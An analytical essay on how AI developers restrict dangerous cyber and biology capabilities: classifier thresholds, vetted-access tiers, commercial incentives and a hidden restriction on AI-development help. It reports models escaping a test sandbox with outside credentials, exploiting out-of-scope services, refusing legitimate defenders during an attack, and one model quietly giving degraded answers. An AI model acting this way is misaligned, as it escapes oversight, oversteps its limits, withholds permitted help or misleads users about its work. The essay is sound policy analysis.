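Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has a probability *p* of being malicious. If answering a malicious request does damage *D* on average, and blocking a harmless one deprives the customer of value *c*, then blocking is better when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. The developer should therefore block requests with *p* above *c*/(*c* + *D*).

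If, for illustration, *c* is $2 and *D* is $10,000, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-5,000 chance of being malicious. If a stronger model raises *D* to $100,000, the cut-off falls to about one in 50,000. The developer now has to block many requests it would have answered before, although the customers and the classifier are the same.

A better classifier counteracts this by identifying harmless requests with more confidence. If it rates a request to repair a program as almost certainly harmless, *p* drops below even the stricter cut-off and the customer gets an answer. Whether restrictions loosen depends on whether the classifier's accuracy increases faster than the damage a missed request could do.

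Both effects applied to Fable 5.1. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, yet its classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Fable 5.1's classifiers still interrupted more harmless work than those on Opus 5, which was weaker at hacking. GPT-6.2's greater danger and weaker resistance to jailbreaks evidently outweighed any improvement in OpenAI's classifiers.

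Data from ordinary use can also help improve a classifier. Anthropic used such data when it tested Fable 5.1's safeguards on cybersecurity conversations from Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It already sold those models, so this part of the work didn't depend on releasing Fable 5 early.

### What a count of blocks leaves out

A classifier may block fewer requests because it makes fewer mistakes, the developer permits more, customers ask different questions, or it misses more attacks. Several of these changes can happen at once. When Anthropic began to allow searches for flaws in source code, the number of blocks would have fallen even if the classifier had not become more accurate.

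Suppose an old version blocks 1,000 requests, 900 harmless and 100 dangerous, and a new version blocks only 450 of them. The developer can truthfully announce 55% fewer blocks, whichever requests are still blocked. If the new version blocks 350 harmless requests and all 100 dangerous ones, it is a large improvement with no loss of safety. If it blocks 430 harmless requests and 20 dangerous ones, 80 dangerous requests now get through.

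For Fable 5.1, Anthropic published something closer to a false positive rate. It had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from the Opus conversations, then measured how many of them each classifier would block. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's. This is better evidence than a count of blocks, though Anthropic chose the conversations and used its own model to judge which were harmless.

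Outsiders can run a simpler check by putting the same harmless questions to each new version. In June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 this way, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used academic test, with Opus 4.8 for comparison. The study describes its false-positive rates as a snapshot, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

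Other independent testers recorded how often Fable 5 fell back to the older model on standard benchmarks, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Repeating such tests on Fable 5.1 and 5.2 would show whether the reported improvement also appears in tests run outside Anthropic, at least on those questions. These tests would not show how often working security engineers and biologists lose help, because their daily requests differ from exam questions and benchmarks.

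### Promises without dates

Neither company gave a date for the looser restrictions it promised. In August Anthropic said it was committed to giving professional biologists a way to use its strongest models, and in September OpenAI said it planned to keep adjusting Astra's safeguards. A drug company could not tell from either statement whether to wait or buy another product.

The companies do give dates for changes they fully control. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, for example, it announced that developers would pay three times the standard rate for its fastest mode until 28 February 2027, and six times from 1 March. It can't be as sure when it will have a better classifier, and a fixed date could lead it to loosen a restriction before the safeguards were ready.

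A developer could avoid that problem by publishing a condition instead of a date. It might promise to allow a certain kind of biology work once an outside test shows that a classifier catches a stated share of dangerous requests and interrupts no more than a stated share of harmless ones. Customers still wouldn't know when the restriction would end, but they could see how far the developer had got. If the developer met the condition and kept the restriction anyway, it would have to explain why.

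## Fuller versions for vetted customers

A drug company or security firm that the public version doesn't serve can apply for vetted access. The developer then learns who is asking, which it can't tell from the request alone. For example, it can distinguish a hospital engineer from a criminal who sends the same request, because the engineer can prove where she works.

### Judging the customer as well as the request

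Vetting changes the probability that a request is malicious, which the developer compares with the cut-off *c*/(*c* + *D*). Suppose 10,000 people each ask for an exploit and 200 of them are malicious. If answering a harmless request is worth $50 (*c*) and answering a malicious one does $10,000 of damage (*D*), the cut-off is about 0.5%. The developer should block all the requests if it can't tell them apart, because 2% are malicious.

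Now suppose the developer vets people first, approving 80% of the honest ones and 1% of the malicious ones. The approved group contains 7,840 honest people and two malicious ones, so about 0.03% of it is malicious. This is far below the cut-off, so the developer should answer this group, although 1,960 honest people still get no answer.

The result depends heavily on *D*. If the two who wrongly pass the vetting are skilled spies who would each do $1 million of damage, the cut-off falls to 0.005% and the developer should refuse even the approved group. It can then apply stricter checks to applicants who want the most dangerous help, or monitor them after approval; Anthropic and OpenAI do both.

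### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic first chose which partners to admit to Project Glasswing, its restricted cybersecurity AI program. On 2 June 2026 it added about 150 organisations to the 50 or so already taking part, and required the newcomers to meet its security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it planned to favour providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers in later rounds. A week after the expansion, members could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

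Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to a second programme from mid-April. It reduced the hacking restrictions on Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful models, and the company described it as free in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. On 6 October Anthropic extended it to Mythos and divided it into three tiers, which it describes in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

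| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank networks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
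| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details and attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must also attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices, and provide evidence about its testers. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

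Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so that staff can review what its automated monitors flag, but it exempts some organisations that already have zero data retention.

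Members may only work on their own systems or do independent research, unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients. Anthropic allows a managed service in which the client receives finished reports and never prompts the model.

The hospital could probably get the engineer what she needs through Defense Access, which covers checking whether a vulnerability is real. If she needed a more elaborate exploit, the hospital would have to qualify for Red Team Access or hire a testing firm that already had it.

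Biologists had to wait longer. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had joined a programme, developed with the US government, that would let life sciences professionals use Mythos models. Until then, researchers in biology and chemistry had been limited to Opus models. By November they could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

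Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Fable 5.2 costs the same.

Some businesses can also use Mythos without joining a verification programme. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, customers with a Claude Enterprise plan have been able to run it inside Claude Security since August. Claude Security scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs, and it now uses Mythos 5.2. Anthropic relies less on checking these customers because it has narrowed the task. They can have Mythos search their company's code, but they don't get a general assistant that will write whatever exploit they ask for.

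### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI ran a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. At the end of April it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, and in May it offered a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to those protecting critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders were still getting many refusals from all the leading models. On 10 August OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak.

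Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the system-level safeguards that screen hacking requests. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work and to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the models completed requests for advanced help, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95%. Removing the system-level safeguards made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused.

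Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires legal attestations, limits them to approved uses and monitors what they do. Since 1 September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. The announcement doesn't give a price for either tier.

The small group that got Astra's full hacking abilities in September included the US government. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. CNA reported that it went first to selected Daybreak Red customers and would reach the rest over the following weeks. By default, customers' API requests must come from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, and OpenAI still limits requests that could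 severely harm critical infrastructure.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would exploit a service outside the scope of the job, a danger that vetting customers doesn't reduce. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber did so in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%.

OpenAI has a separate biology scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

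### What the fuller versions found

The best-known results for GPT-6 Cyber come from OpenAI's researchers, who had access before any customer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), they found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity.

They also examined the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that the model flagged 2,308 potential flaws. The researchers reproduced more than 1,700 of them and wrote working exploits for 948. These exploits could give an ordinary user account full control of a machine. According to CNA, 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, and OpenAI sent the kernel's maintainers 304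 critical findings with proposed fixes.

The work cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). That is about $1,270 for each exploit. The Vanguard USA article also says the owners had patched all the reported flaws, but ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that some of the Linux fixes were still in progress.

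Vetted users have reported results too, mostly through the developers. Anthropic said in June that Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. In a comment published by OpenAI, the security firm SpecterOps said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed at over several weeks of on-and-off attempts.

Trail of Bits, another security firm, describes its own use of the model in *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026). Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see which make it fail. Setting this up for a particular program normally takes expertise. The firm used the model on zlib, a widely used compression library, as part of a project with OpenAI that covers more than 30 open-source programs.

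Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead praised both companies' models in the same week. He said GPT-6 Cyber had found serious flaws in Firefox even after several generations of leading models had helped harden it, and that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in Mozilla's scans. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that an unnamed security firm had confirmed bugs found by Mythos, and that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of them. If so, a team with access to only one developer's model still loses something by lacking the other's.

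These findings show what the fuller versions can do, but not how much of that ability is restricted in the public versions. OpenAI compared the 948 Linux exploits with 166 from GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, so the difference reflects some months of progress in training as well as any restrictions. Tests that compare a fuller version with a more restricted or weaker one, such as ExploitBench, are more useful. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives ExploitBench scores.

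| Test | Fuller version | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws remotely (RemoteExploitBench) | GPT-6 Cyber: 95% | Astra with Daybreak Blue: 0% | ETV Bharat |
| Finding flaws in websites | GPT-6 Cyber: 40.3% | Astra: 32% | ETV Bharat |
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | Mythos 5: 78% | Opus 4.8: 40% | The Decoder |
| Finding published flaws again (CVE Rediscovery) | Mythos 5.2: 89.6% | Opus 5.5 without safeguards: 81.3% | Help Net Security |
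| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | Mythos 5.2: 75.3% | Fable 5.2: 74.6% | Anthropic |

The largest loss is in the first row, where Astra refused every task even for customers whom OpenAI had approved for Daybreak Blue. But the test is small. GPT-6 Cyber scored 95% and failed only one task, which implies about 20 tasks.

Of the 1,829 vulnerabilities in CVE Rediscovery, Mythos 5.2 found roughly 150 more than Opus 5.5. But Anthropic switched off Opus 5.5's safeguards for the test, and Fable 5.2 isn't in the comparison, so the result measures the advantage of a stronger model and doesn't show how much a Fable customer loses. Some of that customer's searches would succeed, because Anthropic has allowed Fable to look for flaws in source code since September.

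Only the last row compares the same model with and without the public restrictions, and the difference is 0.7 percentage points. The loss could be much larger for a biologist, because an average over many scientific tasks hides the effect on the blocked ones.

The developers reported all the scores themselves, and International Business Times notes that independent verification of GPT-6 Cyber's results is limited. Mozilla's severity ratings are the strongest outside evidence, because Mozilla had to fix the flaws.

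### The economics of a weakened version

Companies weakened products on purpose long before AI. IBM once sold a lower-priced version of its laser printer, which was the standard model with added parts that halved its printing speed. In *Damaged Goods* (1996), the economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee showed that a company may spend money making a product worse so that it can charge different customers different prices, and that this can leave every buyer at least as well off.

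Suppose a company has 100 professional and 100 casual customers, and serving them costs nothing. A professional would pay up to $100 for the full product and $50 for a weakened one. A casual customer would pay up to $40 for the full product and $35 for the weakened one. If the company sells only the full product, it charges $100, sells to the professionals alone and earns $10,000. Cutting the price to $40 would attract everyone but bring in only $8,000.

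Now the company adds the weakened product at $35, and the casual customers buy it. The weakened product is worth $15 more than its price to professionals, so the company has to lower the full product's price to $85 to keep them buying it. Nobody is worse off, since the company earns $12,000, the professionals save $15 each, and the casual customers get something at a price they will pay.

Suppose instead that the casual customers would pay $60 for the full product and $55 for the weakened one. If the company sells only the full product, it earns the most, $12,000, by charging everyone $60. If it sells both, it can charge professionals $100 for the full product and casual customers $55 for the weakened one, and earn $15,500. Each professional then pays $40 more, and the casual customers get a worse product at a price just low enough to make up for it. The combined value to buyers and the company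 falls by $500. The weakened version benefits buyers in the first case because the company would otherwise not have sold to the casual customers. In the second case it would have sold to them anyway, so weakening the product mainly raises its profit.

Fable and Mythos don't fit the theory well, because the theory depends on charging more for the full product. At equal prices every professional would choose Mythos, so Anthropic has to separate its customers by vetting them. The restrictions also affect the customers who would probably pay most to remove them. Anthropic turns away some drug developers and charges the others the ordinary rate, whereas a company that only wanted more profit would sell Mythos to any of them at a higher price.

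Anthropic could still benefit commercially with equal token prices. Claude Security is open only to Enterprise customers, so a firm that wants Mythos to scan its code may sign a larger contract than it otherwise would. However, an organisation can apply for every tier of the Cyber Verification Program with an ordinary API account. Applicants also have costs, such as background checks and staff time, that bring Anthropic no revenue.

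The question of who would otherwise go without does apply here. In April the public couldn't buy Mythos Preview, so Fable 5 gave ordinary customers something new, while Glasswing partners got a better model at less than half the price. That resembles the first case. But customers whose work the classifiers block and who can't pass the vetting are worse off than they would be with an unrestricted release at the same price. Deneckere and McAfee's theory can't settle which comparison to use for a dangerous model, because it covers only the effects on buyers and the seller, and the restrictions are meant to protect everyone else.

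### People without the right credentials

The first 50 or so Glasswing partners were mostly US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026), but the June expansion reached more than 15 countries. Foreign researchers can apply for at least the Defense Access tier, since Anthropic accepts national identity cards, which the United States doesn't issue, but the US government helps review applications for the highest tier.

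Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm with no accreditation or published discovery needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a recent report or client reference. A talented newcomer may have none of these. The requirements favour people who already have a public record, partly because Anthropic can check that record easily.

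The barrier to the lowest tier can be small. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic's programme that afternoon. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI has a $1 billion programme that includes subsidised access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. This funding helps organisations that can't afford the models, but it doesn't help researchers who don't qualify for the tier they need.

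Small organisations can also benefit indirectly. OpenAI lets firms such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its cyber models into their products and services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) expanded this arrangement. A hospital, for example, can then buy the protection without passing OpenAI's checks itself, but it depends on the firm's choices and pays the firm's prices.

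Even a quick approval may come too late. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help and they refused. It used an open-source Chinese model instead. A two-day wait is reasonable for planned work but very long during an attack, so organisations have to apply before they need the help. Approval for the lower tier may not be enough either. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights.

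### When vetting fails

A criminal could get a fuller version by lying on an application, bribing an employee of an approved company or stealing an account. A customer's good record doesn't prevent theft, and may make the account more attractive to a thief. Anthropic also relies on applicants' own statements about some of their security practices, such as how often they replace their keys.

The risk that at least one member loses control of its access grows with the number of members. If each member has an independent 0.1% chance of this a year, the chance of at least one failure a year is about 5% with 50 members and over 99% with 5,000. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, so it has to plan for failures as well as try to prevent them.

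Tiers limit the damage from a stolen account, because a thief with a Defense Access account doesn't get everything Mythos can do. Anthropic counts users in the two higher tiers and cuts off every workspace in an organisation that exceeds its limit. Both companies also monitor members, which can reveal a stolen account if the thief behaves unlike its owner. This is harder with a penetration tester's account, because the owner's job also involves attacking computers.

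### Choosing who gets an advantage

A testing firm with a model that does weeks of work in a day can underbid a rival that doesn't have the model. The developer therefore affects competition among its customers whenever it approves one firm before another. Daybreak organisations received Astra itself a few days before the public, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, and OpenAI declined to name the first testers of Astra's full hacking abilities.

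The developers can reply that they have to start with some customers, and that those who protect the most people should come first. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox protect even the rivals of the firms in the programme, which is a good reason to start with Mozilla or the maintainers of Linux. The case for early access is weaker for a security company that sells its findings to its own clients.

Published criteria make favouritism harder. A firm that Anthropic rejects for Red Team Access can compare its application with the list of accepted evidence and reapply after seven days. But Anthropic also decides the new application, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's announcement of the Daybreak tiers describes the kinds of checks the company makes but doesn't list the evidence an applicant needs to pass them.

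## Commercial pressures and conflicts of interest

Anthropic and OpenAI set the safety restrictions on the products they sell. The argument for releasing a model early with restrictions weighs the benefit to all customers against the harm to everyone. But a company has reasons to weigh its own revenue instead of the customers' benefit, and its own liability and reputation instead of the harm to the public. It may do this without deciding to, because managers see sales figures every week and have no comparable figure for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

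### The company's version of the calculation

In the earlier invented example, an unrestricted model is worth $10 million a day to customers, and restrictions reduce that to $9 million. The expected harm is $1 million a day with restrictions and $5 million without them.

Suppose the developer keeps 30% of the value as profit. Suppose also that it bears a share *b* of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost sales. A restricted release then earns it $2.7 million a day minus *b* × $1 million, and an unrestricted one earns $3 million minus *b* × $5 million:

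| Whose gains and losses count | Restricted release, net per day | Unrestricted release, net per day |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $8 million | $5 million |
| The company's, if it bears 40% of the harm | $2.3 million | $1 million |
| The company's, if it bears 10% | $2.6 million | $2.5 million |
| The company's, if it bears 5% | $2.65 million | $2.75 million |

If *b*, the share of the harm that the company bears, is below 7.5%, the company does better without restrictions, although everyone together does much worse. This share can also affect whether the company releases the model at all. If the expected harm with restrictions were $10 million a day, a restricted release would leave everyone together $1 million a day worse off than waiting, but the company would still profit from it unless it bore more than 27% of the harm.

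A company that counts revenue instead of benefit is more cautious in one respect, because it collects only part of the value it creates. If a laboratory discovers a medicine with the model's help, the developer earns money from the tokens but nothing from the patients' recovery. But revenue also includes money that customers would otherwise have paid to a rival. If a firm moves a $1 million contract from OpenAI to Anthropic for a slightly better model, Anthropic gains $1 million while the firm gains only the improvement. This gives developers a reason to release early, which is strongest when rivals' models are similar.

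A company that counts its liability instead of the harm its model could cause has more reason to release early and restrict lightly. Victims of an attack may be unable to prove that a particular model helped the attacker, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of it. Restrictions on biology are meant to prevent the largest harms, which a company has the least financial reason to count in full.

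Concern for reputation can instead push developers toward tighter restrictions. A model that gives a teenager bomb-making instructions could cause a scandal even if the same instructions are in a library. A company that mainly fears scandals will therefore restrict its model too heavily where harm is easy to trace to it, and too lightly where nobody could trace the harm.

The company's losses from a restriction also differ from its customers' losses. If a subscriber loses help with biology but keeps paying the same fee, the company loses no revenue. If the subscriber cancels, the company loses the whole fee, including the part that paid for unrestricted work. Suppose instead that 100 customers pay per request and each spend $1,000 a month, 5% of it on requests that a new restriction would block. If they all stay, the company loses $5,000 a month. If ten of them leave, it loses $14,500. A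 company therefore has more to gain from light restrictions when its customers can switch easily.

### Competition and early release

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that competition may lead AI developers to invest too little in safety. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make products safe. If those incentives are weak and being first is valuable, AI developers may face a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all of them took care but each is tempted to cut corners because the others might.

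Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend another month on safeguards. Each gains 5 if both wait and 3 if both launch now. If only one launches, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. A developer that thinks its rival will wait with probability *p* expects 1 + 4*p* from waiting and 3 + *p* from launching, so it should wait only if *p* is above two-thirds. If a developer gained 6 instead of 4 by launching alone, it should launch regardless of what it expected its rival to do.

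According to Askell and her co-authors, developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain more when everyone takes care, lose less by taking care alone, gain less by cutting corners alone, and do worse when everyone cuts corners. All five conditions correspond to numbers in this example.

Anthropic and OpenAI competed closely in autumn 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to roll out Astra. It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Bloomberg (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 beat the most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic cut Fable's price by 20% with version 5.2 and published a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic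 unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*.

Investors add to the pressure. In June, the *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint said Anthropic and OpenAI were competing closely for business customers and investors, and that both were preparing to sell shares to the public as early as autumn. On 17 November, Bloomberg wrote that Anthropic was days away from going public. OpenAI had postponed its listing until the following year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a figure for which Bloomberg named no source.

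A company about to list its shares has a reason to show investors a new flagship product and fewer frustrated customers. Fable 5.2 was a new flagship with about 55% fewer blocks, so it offered both. But a serious incident in the same weeks could have ruined the share sale, so the listing was also a reason for caution. It isn't possible to tell from the timing alone which reason mattered more.

Two companies that each release a major model every few months will sometimes do so in the same week, so close launch dates don't prove that competition weakened safety work. Better evidence would be a developer that dropped a test or moved a launch forward because of a rival. The nearest thing to this is a policy change in which Anthropic cited less careful competitors when it gave up its earlier promise to pause.

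OpenAI's behaviour that autumn is evidence against a simple race between developers. While it was competing with Anthropic for customers, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and briefly paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. It then gave GPT-6.2 stricter limits on hacking than its predecessor had.

This is consistent with the 2019 theory. OpenAI already had Astra on sale, so it lost less by shelving the next version than it would have by having no flagship. The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents had also shown both companies what they stood to lose together, and both had said slowing down would make sense.

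A company in a hurry to release a model may block more than it would have with another few months of work, as Fable 5's broad classifiers showed. The pressure to loosen restrictions comes after release, when customers who are tired of false positives can switch to a competitor.

### Business buyers and scarce computing capacity

Some commercial pressures favour safety. A bank that lets an agent work on its computers will pay for one that stays within its instructions, and Anthropic can advertise a large improvement in this. It tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

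The bank has much less reason to pay for restrictions on biology, because those protect strangers and the bank gets the same protection whether it buys from Anthropic or from anyone else. Many business customers wanted the safeguards to be less intrusive. In September, Axios suggested that a more intelligent model was no longer enough for a successful launch and that developers also had to address customers' concerns, citing Fable 5.1, which came with new privacy protections for businesses. By November, Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe were trying out Anthropic's alternative to the 30-day retention rule. The alternative keeps the monitored data in the customer's own systems.

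Business buyers reward a developer for making a model reliable and keeping their data private, but only indirectly for stopping it from helping criminals. Buyers may care about misuse if a scandal would embarrass them or lead a government to interrupt the service.

Safety restrictions cost a developer less when its computing capacity is limited. If more customers want the model than the developer can serve, it can block a $20 job for a drug company and use the same machines for a programmer who will also pay $20. The developer loses almost nothing, though the drug company loses as much as it would if capacity were plentiful. When the developer has spare capacity, no other customer is waiting for the machines, so the developer loses the sale.

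Capacity influenced who could use Fable 5. Customers who paid by usage had full access from the first day, while subscribers got it in stages. Anthropic promised to make the model a standard part of subscription plans again when it had enough capacity. By November, Pro subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and Anthropic was giving some customers extra usage to mark the launch of version 5.2. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza Fable 5.2* also reports that the company recommended a cheaper model, Opus 5.5, for most tasks.

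The limits on usage and the restrictions on content loosened over the same months. This doesn't show that Anthropic restricted biology to save capacity. The company never gave that reason, and a developer that only wanted to ration capacity could raise prices or lower everyone's usage limits. The shortage of capacity made broad restrictions less harmful to the business in June, and it may have made fixing them less urgent.

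### The publicity of a dangerous model

When a company announces that a model is too dangerous to release, it also advertises how capable the model is. Critics call this fear-based marketing. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report, they have long argued that AI companies use warnings to sell their products and shut out cheaper open-source alternatives.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Meta, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare politicians into rules that would disadvantage open models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation. Meta had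 its own commercial interest in the issue because it published open models.

Anthropic's best reply is that outsiders have checked the danger. The UK AI Security Institute tested the models' hacking skills, and companies such as Mozilla had to repair the flaws the models found. A developer inventing a danger would not want a government laboratory to measure it. Warnings are also risky for a company selling a product. Three days after Fable 5 came out, a US government order led Anthropic to take it off sale for 19 days.

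The reply answers the claim that the danger is imaginary, but a true warning can also be good advertising. Anthropic got publicity from withholding Mythos Preview and may have given up fewer sales than an outsider would assume. The company was still short of capacity for Fable 5 in June, so it probably couldn't have come close to meeting public demand for Mythos Preview in April. Testing is still needed to establish how dangerous a model is, whatever the company gains from talking about it.

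### Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology mostly turned away potential customers. Another launch restriction, which was invisible at first, applied to potential competitors.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to go through each of Fable 5's new safeguards. The announcement covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but left out a restriction on helping to develop frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed that restriction only in the 319-page system card. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

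The restriction applied to requests for help with work such as building the systems that carry out a model's initial training, connecting large numbers of computers to train it, or designing specialised chips. Instead of passing these requests to an older model, Fable 5 would answer them less effectively. Anthropic named three ways of achieving this:

- It could alter the prompt, the text that the model receives.
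- It could add a "steering vector", a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes.
- It could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of additional or existing weights.

Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, according to the system card. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase the signs of distress it had been monitoring, but does not say how much worse the answers were.

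Anthropic expected the 0.03% of traffic affected to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The traffic figure therefore understates the restriction's effect on those organisations. If they used Fable 5 about as much as everyone else did, roughly 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they used it ten times as much, the share would still have been about 3%. In either case, they would have had no way of knowing which answers were affected.

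#### The stated reason and the objections

Anthropic gave a safety reason. It worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that enforcing this rule inside the product would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

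Researchers objected to the restriction within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that many AI experts accused Anthropic of gatekeeping to harm potential competitors and of making it harder for outsiders to assess the model. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton University, said the restriction had met with "uniform disdain" and caused "a lot of justified anger". Will Brown, head of research at the AI start-up Prime Intellect, told *Wired* that Anthropic seemed to be telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. *Futurism* reported a complaint from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Fable 5's filters were already catching its work on running models efficiently.

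Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI down, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier development and let everyone else have it. The others would then catch up while the leader made no further progress, so the frontier would not advance.

Howard's proposal exposes a weakness in Anthropic's position, since the company was restricting other people's research while continuing its own. The same system card describes Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 for research, including work on steering models. But his proposal wouldn't address Anthropic's stated worry about more developers reaching the frontier without adequate safeguards, because they would reach it sooner under his rule. How reasonable the restriction seems depends largely on whether one thinks Anthropic is more careful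 than the companies it was holding back, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

The available evidence supports both a safety motive and a commercial one. Anthropic had described the risk in a report in February, four months before the launch, so it did not invent the safety reason to answer its critics. The restriction was also narrow, and the company said it would not affect the vast majority of coding work. But it applied to every outside developer, including any with safeguards as good as Anthropic's. The launch announcement described vetted access for security and biology but not for AI development. Anthropic also called the restriction "competitive use safeguards" in a section heading of the system card.

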